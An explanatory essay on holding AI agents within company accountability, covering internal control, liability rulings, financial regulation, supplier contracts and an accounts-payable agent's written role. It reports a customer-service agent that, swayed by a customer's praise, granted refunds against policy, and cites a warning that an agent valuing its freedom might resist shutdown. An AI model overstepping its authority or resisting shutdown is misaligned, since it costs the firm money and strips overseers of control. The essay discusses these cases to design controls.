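# Placing AI Agents Inside Organizational Accountability Structures

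## What accountability means in a firm, and what AI agents change

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that plans steps towards a goal and carries them out through software tools. Companies use agents to answer customers, match invoices, write code and change records. Employees who do this work have job descriptions, managers and approval limits, are subject to audits, and can lose their jobs. A company that wants to hold an agent's work to the same controls has to work out which of them still function when software does the task, and which person is accountable where they don't.

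One refund case shows the difficulty on a small scale. Amla (2026), a senior vice president at the technology services company Kyndryl, describes a customer service agent that began approving refunds against company policy, though nobody had hacked it. After a customer persuaded it to give one refund and then left a glowing public review, the agent granted refunds more freely, favouring customer satisfaction over the company's finances. According to the Korean news site Digital Today, IBM vice president Suja Viswesan described what may be the same case.

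Suppose an AI agent issues refunds that break company policy, and the finance director asks who allowed them. The employee who configured the agent wrote the refund policy into its instructions, and points out that the payment system accepted the refunds anyway. The team that connected the payment system built what the project requested and assumed the instructions would make the agent follow the policy. The manager who approved the project relied on both the employee and the team. All of them may be telling the truth. This is an accountability gap because the agent's action had consequences, but no person had both the duty to answer for it and the power to prevent it.

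### Accountability, and what it is not

The usual academic definition of accountability comes from *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) by Mark Bovens, a Dutch public administration scholar. He defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which is a person or body such as a superior, a court or an audit office. The actor has to explain and justify some conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens treats the possibility of consequences as essential, even if the forum never imposes any, because without it the actor is only volunteering information. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for applications that use language models, adds the standards by which the forum judges. In the refund case, the finance director is the forum and the refund policy is the standard, but the company lacks an actor.

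In a firm, accountability is the duty of an identifiable person or body to explain an outcome to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. People often confuse it with several related ideas.

Causing an outcome is different from being accountable for it. When a customer persuades an AI agent to issue a refund, both the customer and the agent cause the refund, but this doesn't settle who owes the finance director an explanation. The head of customer service can owe one for a refund they never saw.

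Accountability is also distinct from doing the task. *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (2024), a survey of the research, uses "responsibility" for explicit obligations defined in advance, and "accountability" for the obligation to report one's conduct to an authority and justify it. A manager who hands a task to a clerk or an agent must still answer for the result, unless the firm deliberately transfers that duty too.

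Legal liability, which the next section covers, concerns what a court or regulator can impose. A company might owe nobody money over the refunds and still badly need an internal explanation.

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), a philosophical account, separates the obligation to justify and explain from blame, which it treats as being a fitting target of resentment. It holds that blame comes into play only if the explanation fails. This distinction matters when a firm asks someone to answer for an agent. If the agent issues a bad refund, a person who can show that the limits were sensible and the checks ran has answered for it, and may deserve no blame.

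Even without AI agents, so many people contribute to what an organization does that an outsider cannot tell who should account for it. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands. A forum can respond by holding the organization as a whole to account, by starting at the top and letting each level question the one below, by holding every member answerable for everything, or by judging each individual on their actual contribution. Bovens finds the individual approach the most morally adequate, but it is hard to apply in the refund case, where each contribution looks reasonable on its own. The hierarchical approach works better there, provided that someone's position in the hierarchy includes responsibility for the agent.

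In the refund case, the company had given no one the job of capping refunds, though someone could have set a cap without foreseeing the flattering review. Explaining that failure does not require the stronger view, held by some philosophers, that machines that learn create a "responsibility gap". *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) traces this idea to Andreas Matthias, who argued that no human can be responsible for a machine whose behaviour nobody could in principle predict.

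### Internal control

Firms give people such jobs through internal control, the processes that provide reasonable assurance that a firm's operations, reports and legal compliance are sound. Accountants and auditors generally work from the 2013 framework issued by the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), a body sponsored by five accounting, finance and audit associations. The framework's definition explicitly excludes absolute assurance. It also describes internal control as something people carry out at every level of the organization, not merely as manuals, systems and forms.

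The framework has five components, and COSO attaches numbered principles to each. The ones on authority, accountability and control activities matter most here.

- The control environment consists of the standards, processes and structures on which everything else rests. Under principle 3, management sets up structures, reporting lines and appropriate authorities and responsibilities, with the board overseeing it. Under principle 5, the organization holds individuals accountable for their part in internal control.
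- Risk assessment identifies what could stop the firm from meeting its objectives. A customer who argues an agent into a refund belongs on that list.
- Control activities are the actions that carry out management's directions for reducing risk. Principle 10 calls for activities that bring risks down to an acceptable level, principle 11 for general controls over technology, and principle 12 for policies that establish what the firm expects, with procedures that put them into action.
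- Information and communication gives people what they need to do their part, including knowledge of what their part is.
- Monitoring checks whether all the components are present and working, and reports failures to those who can correct them.

The refund company met half of principle 12. It had a policy but no procedure to put it into action, such as a rule in the payment system that rejects any refund outside the permitted period. Under principle 3, someone would have been responsible for asking for that rule.

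COSO holds that its framework still applies to generative AI. *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (2026) applies the same components to language models, requires a named owner for each tool, and tells firms to treat a model's output as a claim that needs evidence. In one example, an agent that reconciles accounts posts an entry by itself only when its confidence in the match exceeds a threshold that the firm has validated and the entry triggers no policy exception. A person reviews all other entries. Changing the threshold requires approval from several parties, a logged record, and a later check of sample entries. Because the guidance consists of professional advice and illustrations, it doesn't measure how much error this arrangement removes, but it does show that an auditor could examine an agent's work with familiar methods.

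Principle 5 is harder to carry over to AI agents because it is about holding *individuals* accountable, and a firm that gives an agent a clerk's work has one fewer individual in the process.

### How an agent works

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, August 2026), a report that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, describes an agent as working in a loop of planning, acting and observing. The language model plans how to make progress on the task. A surrounding program, the harness, turns the model's output into an action, such as a database query. The harness then feeds the outcome back to the model, which plans again. Reid and colleagues do not count a system without this loop as an agent.

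A refund request might take three passes through the loop. On the first, the model plans to look up the order, the harness runs the search, and the result shows a purchase made 60 days ago. On the second, the model plans to check the policy, and the result shows a 30-day limit. On the third, with the customer's pleading also in its input, the model outputs an instruction to pay. If the harness has no checkpoint at that step and the payment system has no rule of its own, the refund is paid.

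Two properties determine how much damage such a loop can do. An agent's action space is the set of actions its tools and permissions allow, and its autonomy is the degree to which it decides how to act without a person's approval. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), illustrates the difference with software engineering agents. One can search and read any file to diagnose a fault, but it cannot change anything or reach outside systems, so it has considerable autonomy within a small action space. Another can browse the web and modify files, but a person must approve each step, so it has little autonomy despite its large action space.

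The distinction also explains how the refund company's staff could all hold someone else responsible. The team that connected the payment system controlled the agent's tools and permissions, which determine its action space. The employee who configured the agent controlled its instructions and the level of human involvement, which determine its autonomy. Each could reasonably think the other had provided the safeguard. The manager approved the combination of action space and autonomy without asking about either.

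### What carries over from human staff

Reid and colleagues point out that organizations have always had to coordinate imperfect actors, and that several of their methods for doing so also apply to AI agents. A firm can restrict each role to the permissions it needs, separate duties so that no single actor both initiates and approves a consequential action, keep audit trails, and investigate suppliers before relying on them.

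These methods probably survive because they depend little on what the actor wants or fears. A payment limit stops a careless clerk, a dishonest clerk and a piece of software in the same way. Separated duties are harder to carry over because they need two parties that do not make the same mistakes, and two copies of one agent are likely to make the same ones.

### What does not

Reid and colleagues list speed first among the assumptions that break. A failure can spread through a system faster than a person can step in, and oversight that relies on staff escalating problems at a human pace becomes overloaded. For example, a reviewer who needs ten minutes to check a refund properly can check 48 in an eight-hour day. If agents propose 2,000 refunds a day, the reviewer has about 14 seconds for each, but the approvals will still be recorded under the reviewer's name.

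Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *The Responsibility Vacuum*, formally define this condition. A responsibility vacuum exists when a decision takes effect and no one had both the authority to make it and the capacity to understand it. Let *G* be the rate at which decisions come up for approval and *H* the rate at which a person can meaningfully verify them. While *G* stays at or below *H*, the reviewer can answer for each decision. Once *G* exceeds *H* by some multiple, which depends on the work and the reviewer, review becomes a ritual in which the reviewer looks at a proxy, such as a green tick from an automated test, and signs. Better tools or training can raise that multiple, but the number of agents can keep growing while a reviewer's hours are limited.

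This argument is derived rather than measured, and it depends on conditions that a firm can change, especially that a person approves every decision individually and that nobody owns the decisions as a batch. It therefore counts more against the common practice of individual sign-off at high volume than against human accountability in general.

*Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (2026) defines a "verifiability gap" as the amount by which the verification that delegated authority requires exceeds the firm's remaining capacity to verify. The gap does not depend on whether the decisions were right, so a company whose agent paid only proper refunds could still be unable to show an auditor why the agent paid them.

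The second assumption that AI agents break is that staff err independently. If one clerk in fifty grants refunds too easily, the firm loses a little money at one desk. But fifty copies of an agent come from one specification, and Reid and colleagues warn that a single flaw then repeats across all of them, producing correlated failures with no counterpart in a workforce of independently minded employees. An argument that wins a refund from one copy will probably win refunds from the rest, and customers talk to each other. However, a flaw that every copy shares should also turn up in a fairly small sample of cases, and one correction can remove it everywhere.

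An employee who approved a strange payment in March can usually explain it in June. But agent identities are transient, as Reid and colleagues note, and a copy started for a single task may be gone within minutes. Any account the firm gives later has to come from its records and from a person.

Deterrence fails most completely because, according to Reid and colleagues, dismissal and liability do not apply to agents. Using a definition close to Bovens's, Kun (2025) similarly concludes in *Can AI be Accountable?* that people often cannot question today's AI or discuss its conduct with it, let alone sanction it. Even an agent that explained itself perfectly would still not be subject to sanctions.

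*Governing AI Agents* (2025) warns that building an agent that minds being punished could backfire. An agent that valued its own money could have interests that conflict with those of its principal, the person or organization on whose authority it acts. An agent that valued its freedom might resist being shut down, and shutdown is one of the main ways to stop a misbehaving agent. *How to Count AIs* (2026), by contrast, argues that the law will need the option of holding agents themselves accountable, in addition to their principals or instead of them. The argument assumes that agents have their own goals and pursue them in ways their principals cannot predict. Even if it holds for a future economy full of such agents, it gives a company no way to hold its refund agent accountable today. Reid and colleagues draw the more practical conclusion that each agent needs an identifiable party who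 answers for its actions, the business process it carries out and the guardrails around it.

### Treating the agent as an employee

Some companies instead give AI agents a place among the staff. *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance and found that 23% worked in organizations that list AI agents on organizational or workflow charts. The managers then reviewed the same documents, which contained built-in errors. Some managers were told that an AI tool had produced the drafts, some that an "AI employee" had, and some that a human employee had.

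The label made no statistically significant difference to the main outcomes across the whole sample, but it did among managers whose organizations already put agents on the org chart. Compared with the "tool" label, "AI employee" cut the share of errors these managers caught by 7 percentage points, or about 16%, and raised requests for additional review by 22 points. It also led them to assign about 9 points less accountability to themselves and 8 points more to the AI system. When asked in an interview whose fault an AI's mistake would be, one manager replied, "it's not on you as a human, it's on the technology".

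The paper is preliminary, and the effect appears only in a subgroup. The researchers also did not assign the charts at random. Firms that put agents on their charts are larger, more often in technology or finance, and keener on AI, so the experiment cannot show that drawing the chart causes the lapse. The result is still a warning, because the managers shifted accountability towards the AI agent, which cannot bear it. Wiles and colleagues call this an accountability wedge, a difference between who seems responsible and whom the firm can hold responsible. They suggest that firms that want agents on the chart pair each one with a person who is ultimately responsible for its work, and set review standards so that managers cannot pass a document upwards instead of reading it.

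## Who must answer in law: the firm, its officers and its suppliers

No court can fine an AI agent or order it to pay damages. If a manager blames an "AI employee" for a faulty document, courts and regulators will turn to the company that used the agent, and sometimes to its executives or the suppliers who built the agent. A company must answer a customer's lawsuit even if it put nobody in charge of the agent.

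### Why an agent is not a legal person

A legal person is a human being or an organization that can hold its own rights and duties, and so can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Companies are legal persons because statutes let people create them by registration. The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* points out that AI systems currently have no legally recognized status. It proposes imposing legal duties on AI agents, even without giving them rights, so that a court could find that an agent had broken the law. Anyone the agent had harmed would still need a defendant with money, because AI has no liability insurance or bank account, as a letter from the University of San Diego (2025) observed in support of a California bill on AI liability.

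In law, an agent is normally a person who acts for a principal and can commit the principal to a contract. A language model connected to a payment system is an agent only in the engineering sense, but it can still commit a firm to a contract. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, two parties' software can form a contract even if no one reviewed what the software did.

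### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known ruling on a company's liability for what its software tells customers concerns Air Canada's website chatbot. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked it about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that people who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page where the airline ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought two full-fare tickets and applied in time. Air Canada refused to refund the difference, although an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

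Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), tribunal member Christopher Rivers treated it as negligent misrepresentation. A claimant has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care and negligently made a misleading statement, and that they reasonably relied on it and suffered a loss as a result. Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had no reason to think one part of the website less reliable than another. He ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, of which C$650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees.

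Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from "one of its agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot, and gave no reason. Rivers inferred that this "in effect" made the chatbot a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". Accounts of the case often present that inference as Air Canada's own argument. The airline's actual argument was arguably worse, since employers are ordinarily liable for what their staff tell customers in the course of their work.

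The decision is a weak precedent. It does not bind other courts, and Rivers decided it on written submissions. The law firm Lenczner Slaght (2024) noted that the parties apparently offered no evidence about what kind of system the chatbot was or who had designed it. Air Canada also relied on its contract terms but never filed them, so the tribunal did not decide whether better-documented terms would have protected the airline. Because the ruling rests on a lack of reasonable care, a company that had tested and monitored its chatbot properly might have won, though Rivers did not say how much testing would have been enough.

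### Later cases

A regional court in Munich took a stricter line in May 2026, after Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, wrongly linked a publishing house to subscription scams. German law makes an ordinary search engine liable for other people's content only after someone has notified it of a manifest infringement. But the court held Google directly liable because the summary contained assertions found nowhere in the pages it cited (Vetrugno, 2026, *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*). Google had introduced the system and controlled its algorithms, so it had to answer for the result. The court also rejected the defence that users should have checked the summary themselves.

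Vetrugno lists decisions from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm that reach similar results under different branches of German law. He concludes that any company that puts a generative system between itself and the public is now responsible for what the system tells people. The law may be moving that way, but it is early to say so, because the Munich ruling is an interim injunction that Google is set to appeal (So, 2026, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*) and the Hamm court has allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

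The Hangzhou Internet Court reached a very different result in January 2026. A chatbot app had given a user the wrong address for a university campus, insisted that it was right, promised to pay 100,000 yuan if it was wrong, and suggested that the user sue. The user sued and lost. Liang, writing for the law firm Gowling WLG, reports that the court found AI is not a legal subject and cannot act as anyone's representative, so the chatbot's promise did not bind the company that developed and ran the app. The court also classed generative AI as a service, so the user had to prove fault, and an error alone was not enough. According to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”*, the court based its refusal to attribute the promise to the company on the specific circumstances of the case.

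A chatbot is not a legal person, but that does not settle whether the company behind it has to pay. The two cases seem to differ in what each company had set up its system to do. Air Canada's chatbot was answering questions about the airline's fares on its own website, where customers would naturally rely on it. The Hangzhou app was a general-purpose chatbot discussing someone else's campus, and few users would expect it to be authorized to give away its operator's money. A retailer's refund agent is much closer to the Air Canada case, and it can pay out money as well as promise it.

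### California's AB 316

California law bars defendants from arguing that AI autonomously caused the harm a plaintiff alleges. Assembly Bill 316 added this rule to the state's Civil Code as section 1714.46, and it has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. The text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* (2026) covers any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the AI, so the rule applies to a retailer that uses a refund agent as well as to the company that trained the agent's model.

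AB 316 removes only this defence. A defendant can still present evidence about causation, whether anyone could have foreseen the harm, and the comparative fault of other people or companies. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316* (2025) reports that business groups had objected that an earlier version might stop defendants from presenting any evidence about an AI system. The California Legislature's *AB 316* (2025) records that senators amended the bill in September 2025 to clarify which defences and evidence it still allows.

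According to the legislators, the law changes little for now. The California Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no defendant who had used the defence successfully. In an earlier analysis, *AB 316* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection rejected the trade group TechNet's warning that the bill risked imposing strict liability, meaning liability without proof of fault. A plaintiff in California still has to prove every element of the claim.

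The remaining argument, about foreseeability, may matter more than the one the state abolished. If a travel company's agent cancels the wrong customer's booking, the company cannot defend itself by saying that the agent acted on its own. It can still argue that no reasonable company would have foreseen the error, which is more plausible the less predictable the agent is. The Assembly committee expected autonomous AI to strain the idea of causation for this reason. A company would struggle to argue this if its own tests had shown the agent cancelling the wrong bookings. Skipping the tests would not help much, because courts judge negligence by what a reasonable company would have foreseen.

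### What executives certify

The liability described so far falls on the company. Some laws also apply to the individuals who run it. The most important for financial records is the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom.

Section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires the chief executive and the chief financial officer of a listed company to sign a certification with each periodic financial report. They certify that they have reviewed the report, that to their knowledge it contains no material falsehood, and that the financial statements fairly present the company's condition. They also certify that they are responsible for the company's internal controls, have evaluated them, and have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about significant deficiencies. Section 906 makes it a crime to certify a report while knowing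 that it does not meet that section's requirements.

Under section 404, management must assess its internal control over financial reporting every year and publish the result. At larger companies, the external auditor must also give an opinion on those controls. Management may not call the controls effective if it finds even one material weakness, which is a deficiency that leaves a reasonable possibility that a material error in the accounts will go undetected. Most US companies use the COSO framework for the assessment.

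Neither section mentions AI, but if an agent posts journal entries or matches invoices to payments, the controls over it are part of what the two executives certify. The executives don't guarantee that every entry is correct, since much of the certification depends on what they know. But they cannot honestly report having evaluated the controls if nobody has tested those that apply to the agent. Section 302 also requires them to disclose any fraud, however small, that involves employees with a significant role in internal controls. This duty fits agents badly because an agent is not an employee. If an agent invented an invoice, the company would have to decide whether that revealed a deficiency in its controls.

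### The UK Senior Managers Regime

UK financial regulation assigns responsibility to individuals before anything has gone wrong. Under the Senior Managers Regime, each person in a designated senior role at a bank, insurer or other regulated firm has a written statement of their responsibilities. If the firm breaks a regulatory requirement, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) or the Prudential Regulation Authority can take action against the senior manager responsible for the part of the business where the breach occurred. The regulator must show that the manager did not take the steps that could reasonably be expected of someone in that position.

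This closes the accountability gap in the refund case fairly directly. If the retailer had been a bank, the regulator would have used the statements of responsibilities to find the manager in charge of refunds, and then asked what that manager had done to limit them. The conduct rules for senior managers also require them to delegate only to an appropriate person and to oversee how that person does the work. An AI agent is not a person, so a manager who gives it a task can point only to the people who run it.

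In its September 2025 statement of its approach to AI, the FCA said that it did not plan extra rules for AI and would rely on existing ones, including the Senior Managers Regime. In January 2026 it opened a review, led by Sheldon Mills, of how advanced AI, including agents, could change retail finance. The same month the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticized the regulators' wait-and-see approach and asked the FCA to explain, by the end of 2026, how much assurance senior managers should have about the AI systems in their charge. The committee had a point, because it is hard for a manager to take "reasonable steps" without knowing whether checking a weekly sample of an agent's decisions would count as one.

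In a November 2025 consultation, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial regulator, proposed AI guidelines for all financial institutions that expressly cover generative AI and AI agents. Boards and senior management would oversee AI risk. Each institution would keep an inventory of its AI uses, rate each use by its impact, its complexity and the institution's reliance on it, and apply controls in proportion to the ratings.

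Directors outside finance have more general oversight duties. Vetrugno argues that a board can be accountable for an AI system without understanding every output, provided it has set up the means to control the system.

### Oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act regulates both the company that uses an AI system and the people who oversee it. Its strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, which include AI for screening or ranking job applicants, assessing creditworthiness and controlling critical infrastructure. An ordinary refund agent would usually fall outside that category.

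Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The overseers must be able to understand its capabilities and limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to keep in mind automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output without enough checking. The later section on human approval covers how well people manage that.

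Article 26 requires the deployer, the organization that uses the system, to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", along with the support they need. A junior employee who sees a problem but has no power to stop the system would not meet that standard. The deployer must also monitor the system, suspend its use if the system may present a serious risk, report serious incidents, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months.

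For remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd, Article 14 also bars the deployer from acting on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorized people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can lift this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it would be disproportionate. The rule applies separation of duties to a machine's output, but it only works if the second person checks the faces instead of relying on the first person's answer.

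These duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them. As of December 2026, the rules are set to take effect on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. In August, Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) described the more consequential high-risk rules as still ahead. A company that buys a recruitment agent now could easily still be using it when the rules take effect.

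### The companies behind the agent

Few firms build every part of an agent. The agent framework from Singapore's IMDA describes a chain of model developers, platform providers, tool providers, system providers, deployers and end users. In the refund case, one company might train the language model, a second host it, a third supply the connection to the payment system, and a fourth assemble these into a refund agent and sell it to the retailer. One organization can fill several roles. For example, a retailer that builds its own agent is both system provider and deployer.

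IMDA says that deployers remain accountable for what their agents do, and advises them to clarify each party's obligations in contracts. It does not specify what each supplier should be responsible for. A sensible starting point is to make each party answer for what it can control or observe better than the others.

| Party | What it controls | What it should answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training, model versions and built-in safeguards | Accurate information about the model's limits, and the effects of changing it |
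| Platform provider | Hosting, agent identities, access settings and logging | Reliable records and a working way to cut off access |
| Tool provider | The connection to an outside system, such as payments | Secure access and correct execution of each instruction |
| System provider | Instructions, choice of model and tools, and default limits | Whether the agent performs as sold, including after an update |
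| Deployer | Purpose, permissions, data and human approval | The decision to use the agent, its limits and its effect on customers |

End users have a smaller role, mainly to use the agent as instructed and report problems. Under this division, the retailer would answer for the bad refunds if the product let it set a cap and it never did. If the product had no such setting, the system provider would also have to explain the omission, though the retailer would still have chosen to connect an uncapped agent to its payments.

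### What the contract needs

IMDA suggests that deployers consider contract terms on security arrangements, performance guarantees and data protection. A company that must answer for an agent's actions also needs the following terms, because without them it may be unable to carry out its own duties.

- **Notice of model changes.** When a supplier replaces the model, an agent with the same instructions can start to behave differently. The deployer needs to know early enough to repeat its tests, and preferably to keep the old version until they are finished. At PwC Singapore, whose report-drafting agents are among IMDA's case studies, the development team monitors for model changes and puts updates through the firm's standard change process.
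- **Access to logs.** IMDA tells deployers to ask whether a product records tool calls and access history. If the supplier holds those records, the deployer needs a right to obtain them quickly, in a usable form, and after the contract ends. The section on tracing actions covers what they should contain.
- **Incident notice.** A fault that one customer discovers probably affects every customer with the same agent. The supplier should have to report breaches and serious faults within a fixed period, including those found elsewhere. High-risk deployers in the EU will have reporting duties of their own, which they cannot meet if their supplier stays silent.
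- **Power to suspend.** The deployer should be able to stop the agent and withdraw its credentials at once, without the supplier's consent or a financial penalty. It also needs to know what happens to unfinished work, because an agent stopped between charging a customer and recording the sale leaves a mess behind it.

Large customers can negotiate such terms, while a small retailer will probably have to accept the supplier's standard contract. IMDA advises firms in that position to reconsider the deployment. If a product lacks important security and control features, they can choose another, build their own, or limit the agent's role, for example by keeping sensitive data away from it.

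For high-risk systems, Article 25 of the EU AI Act requires the provider and its component suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. A deployer can also become a provider unintentionally, because the article applies the provider's obligations to any company that puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or turns an ordinary system to a high-risk use.

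### Should deployers answer for a model they cannot inspect?

The case for holding the deployer accountable is that it chose to use the agent, decided what the agent could access, and benefits from the work. It is also the only company in the chain that most customers have heard of. A bank is still accountable for a bad loan even if it couldn't know what the loan officer was thinking. It is expected to set lending limits and check samples of the officer's decisions, and it can do the same with software.

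In *Redrawing the AI Map*, Hydari and Muzaffar (2026) explain why responsibility tends to stay with the customer firm even when the work moves elsewhere. They separate the interface boundary, where someone requests and routes a task, from the accountability boundary, where someone reviews the result, signs it off and defends it later. Agents make the interface boundary easy to move, but the accountability boundary moves with it only if the output is easy to verify and responsibility can be transferred. An accounting firm might therefore hand the extraction of figures from documents to an outside agent but keep the audit sign-off. The paper illustrates this theory but doesn't test it on data, though the refund case fits it well enough.

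Hydari and Muzaffar also describe a burden that the customer firm may not notice, which they call "rule debt". Decision rules that used to be kept in approval software, with an owner and a version history, move into an agent's informal instructions, where they have neither. The work of finding, testing and reconciling these rules then accumulates. The retailer that wrote its refund policy into a prompt had begun to build up rule debt, and it would have remained responsible for the refunds even if the agent had run on a supplier's servers.

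The case against holding deployers solely responsible is that they cannot oversee or detect everything that might go wrong. Elsayed and Jones (2026), in *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, interviewed ten AI governance practitioners and experts and drew on a survey of 370 executives. They report that regulators want responsibility to lie with the deployer, not the model vendor, while practitioners find it difficult to keep human oversight over every agent and decision. One asked, "Where's the kill switch in the chain?" Ten interviews cannot show how common the difficulty is, and Elsayed and Jones work for Credo AI, which sells AI governance software. But there are clearly faults that a deployer cannot find. For example, training may have left a model with a flaw that shows up once in a hundred thousand cases, and only the developer can look for it across all customers and then retrain the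 model. If deployers are liable for all the harm from such flaws, the developer has less reason to do either.

Both arguments are right about some failures. The retailer could have capped its refunds without access to the model's inner workings, so it is fair to hold it responsible for not doing so. If an unannounced update had made the model stop following instructions, the developer should have provided most of the explanation. The retailer would still owe its customers a remedy, but could then try to recover the money from its supplier. Whether it succeeded would depend on the contract, and legislators have started to intervene in such contracts.

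### Proposals to make developers liable

The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, has drafted a model bill that would treat a frontier developer as the manufacturer of its AI model unless a third party altered the model substantially and unforeseeably. Developers, distributors and deployers could be jointly and severally liable, which normally lets an injured person recover full damages from any one of them. The companies would then divide the damages according to how much each actually contributed to the harm. The bill would void contracts between businesses that shift a frontier developer's liability onto others. Another model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, so victims would not have to prove negligence or a defect.

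Existing product liability law is moving in a similar direction. Axios reports that a new EU directive will make it easier, from 9 December 2026, to claim compensation for harm from defective commercial AI software. The directive covers injury, damage to private property and loss of personal data, so it would not compensate a retailer that had paid too many refunds. In the United States, Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Order Can’t Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* describes a ruling that allowed liability to extend beyond the company behind the user-facing application, and warns that courts could extend it to the whole AI supply chain.

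Members of the US Congress have also proposed a federal law, the AI LEAD Act, which would allow product liability claims against AI companies and bar enforcement of some contract clauses that limit liability. The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee in September 2025, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*.

The SAFE AI Act, a separate and more recent proposal, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties and place government evaluators inside AI companies. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes it as a discussion draft with one Republican backer. It was not law as of 4 December 2026, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. As described, the liability rule would help a bystander whose account an agent had emptied. It is less clear that the rule would help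 a deployer that lost its own money, because a deployer is a customer of the developer or of another company in the supply chain. For now, deployers have to rely on their contracts.

### When the agents of several firms interact

Contracts work best in a chain, where each company knows its supplier, and less well when agents from different firms deal with each other directly. For example, a retailer's purchasing agent might detect that garden chairs are running low and order more than usual. The manufacturer's sales agent registers the extra demand and warns its customers of a shortage. The purchasing agent responds with a larger order, and a haulier's agent reserves lorries for all of it. Each agent stays within its limits, but the retailer ends up with more chairs than it can sell before the season ends.

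Reid and colleagues warn that interactions between agents can cause failures that no single organization's controls can address. They classify deployments by how much governance the agents share.

Under singular governance, one organization governs every agent in the system. It can change any agent's permissions or shut down the whole system, so the methods in this and later sections apply in full. If the retailer had run all three agents itself, one employee could have stopped the orders.

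Under federated governance, several organizations deploy agents in a shared environment, such as an online marketplace, and agree to common rules. Each can still control its own agent, but none can control the whole system alone. Reid and colleagues expect new failures because the members' incentives differ. The manufacturer in the example has no strong reason to discourage large orders. Before joining, the retailer should therefore settle which records members must keep and share, who may suspend another member's agent, how quickly members must report a fault, and how they will divide a loss. Without shared records, three companies could each produce a log showing that their own agent behaved properly without being able to show how the shortage began.

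In open environments, agents meet over public infrastructure with no central authority. A firm may not know who operates the other agent or what else that agent is connected to. Practitioners told Elsayed and Jones that they worry about a company's agent interacting with a third party's agent that has unauthorized access to a fourth or fifth party. The firm has no contract with those parties and may have no way of learning that they exist.

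The firm still answers for its own agent. Under AB 316, a defendant in California can offer evidence of another company's comparative fault, but it needs to identify that company and obtain the evidence. Reid and colleagues advise organizations to work out which kind of environment a system operates in, and where their own control ends, before deciding whether to deploy it. The retailer cannot control the other agents in an open market, but it can limit how many chairs its own agent may buy without approval.

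## Defining the agent's role and limits

A limit on how many garden chairs a purchasing agent may order works only if somebody chose the number, wrote it down and built it into the ordering system. The agent's written role, which resembles a job description, records such choices. An employee told to "process supplier invoices" brings training, common sense and a wish to keep the job, and will usually ask before doing something strange. An AI agent may not, so its role has to spell out what a job description can leave unsaid.

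In *Don't Blame the Bot*, Trent (2026) gives the example of an IT agent that could delete almost anything because it was told to "clean up the environment." Trent's better version tells the agent to delete records more than 90 days old from a dataset that no live system uses, never to touch live data or backups, and to stop and ask if the number of records exceeds a set figure.

### A worked example: accounts payable

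Suppose a retailer receives about 80 supplier invoices a day. Usually, four are for more than £2,000 each, and the other 76 total about £30,000. The retailer wants an agent to handle the routine part of accounts payable: checking invoices and arranging to pay them. Its role might look like this.

| Part of the role | Entry for the accounts-payable agent |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Match invoices to purchase orders and delivery records, and schedule the correct ones for payment on their due date |
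| Permitted actions | Read the accounts-payable mailbox, record matched invoices in the ledger, schedule payments, and send suppliers a standard email asking for a missing order number |
| Data | Read-only access to purchase orders, delivery records and the supplier list; no access to payroll, customer records or staff mailboxes |
| Money limits without approval | £2,000 against any one order, £10,000 a week to any one supplier, and £40,000 a day in total; an invoice may exceed its order by 1% or £20, whichever is less |
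| Money limits with approval | £25,000 against any one order; above that, the agent only collects the documents |
| Forbidden acts | Adding suppliers, changing bank details, altering orders or delivery records, changing its own limits, starting other agents |
| Escalation | New bank details, a possible duplicate, a missing delivery record, pressure to pay urgently, or any case the role does not cover; the invoice stays unpaid until a person decides |
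| Review and expiry | Authority ends after six months unless the retailer renews it; immediate review after a wrong payment or a change of model, instructions or tools |

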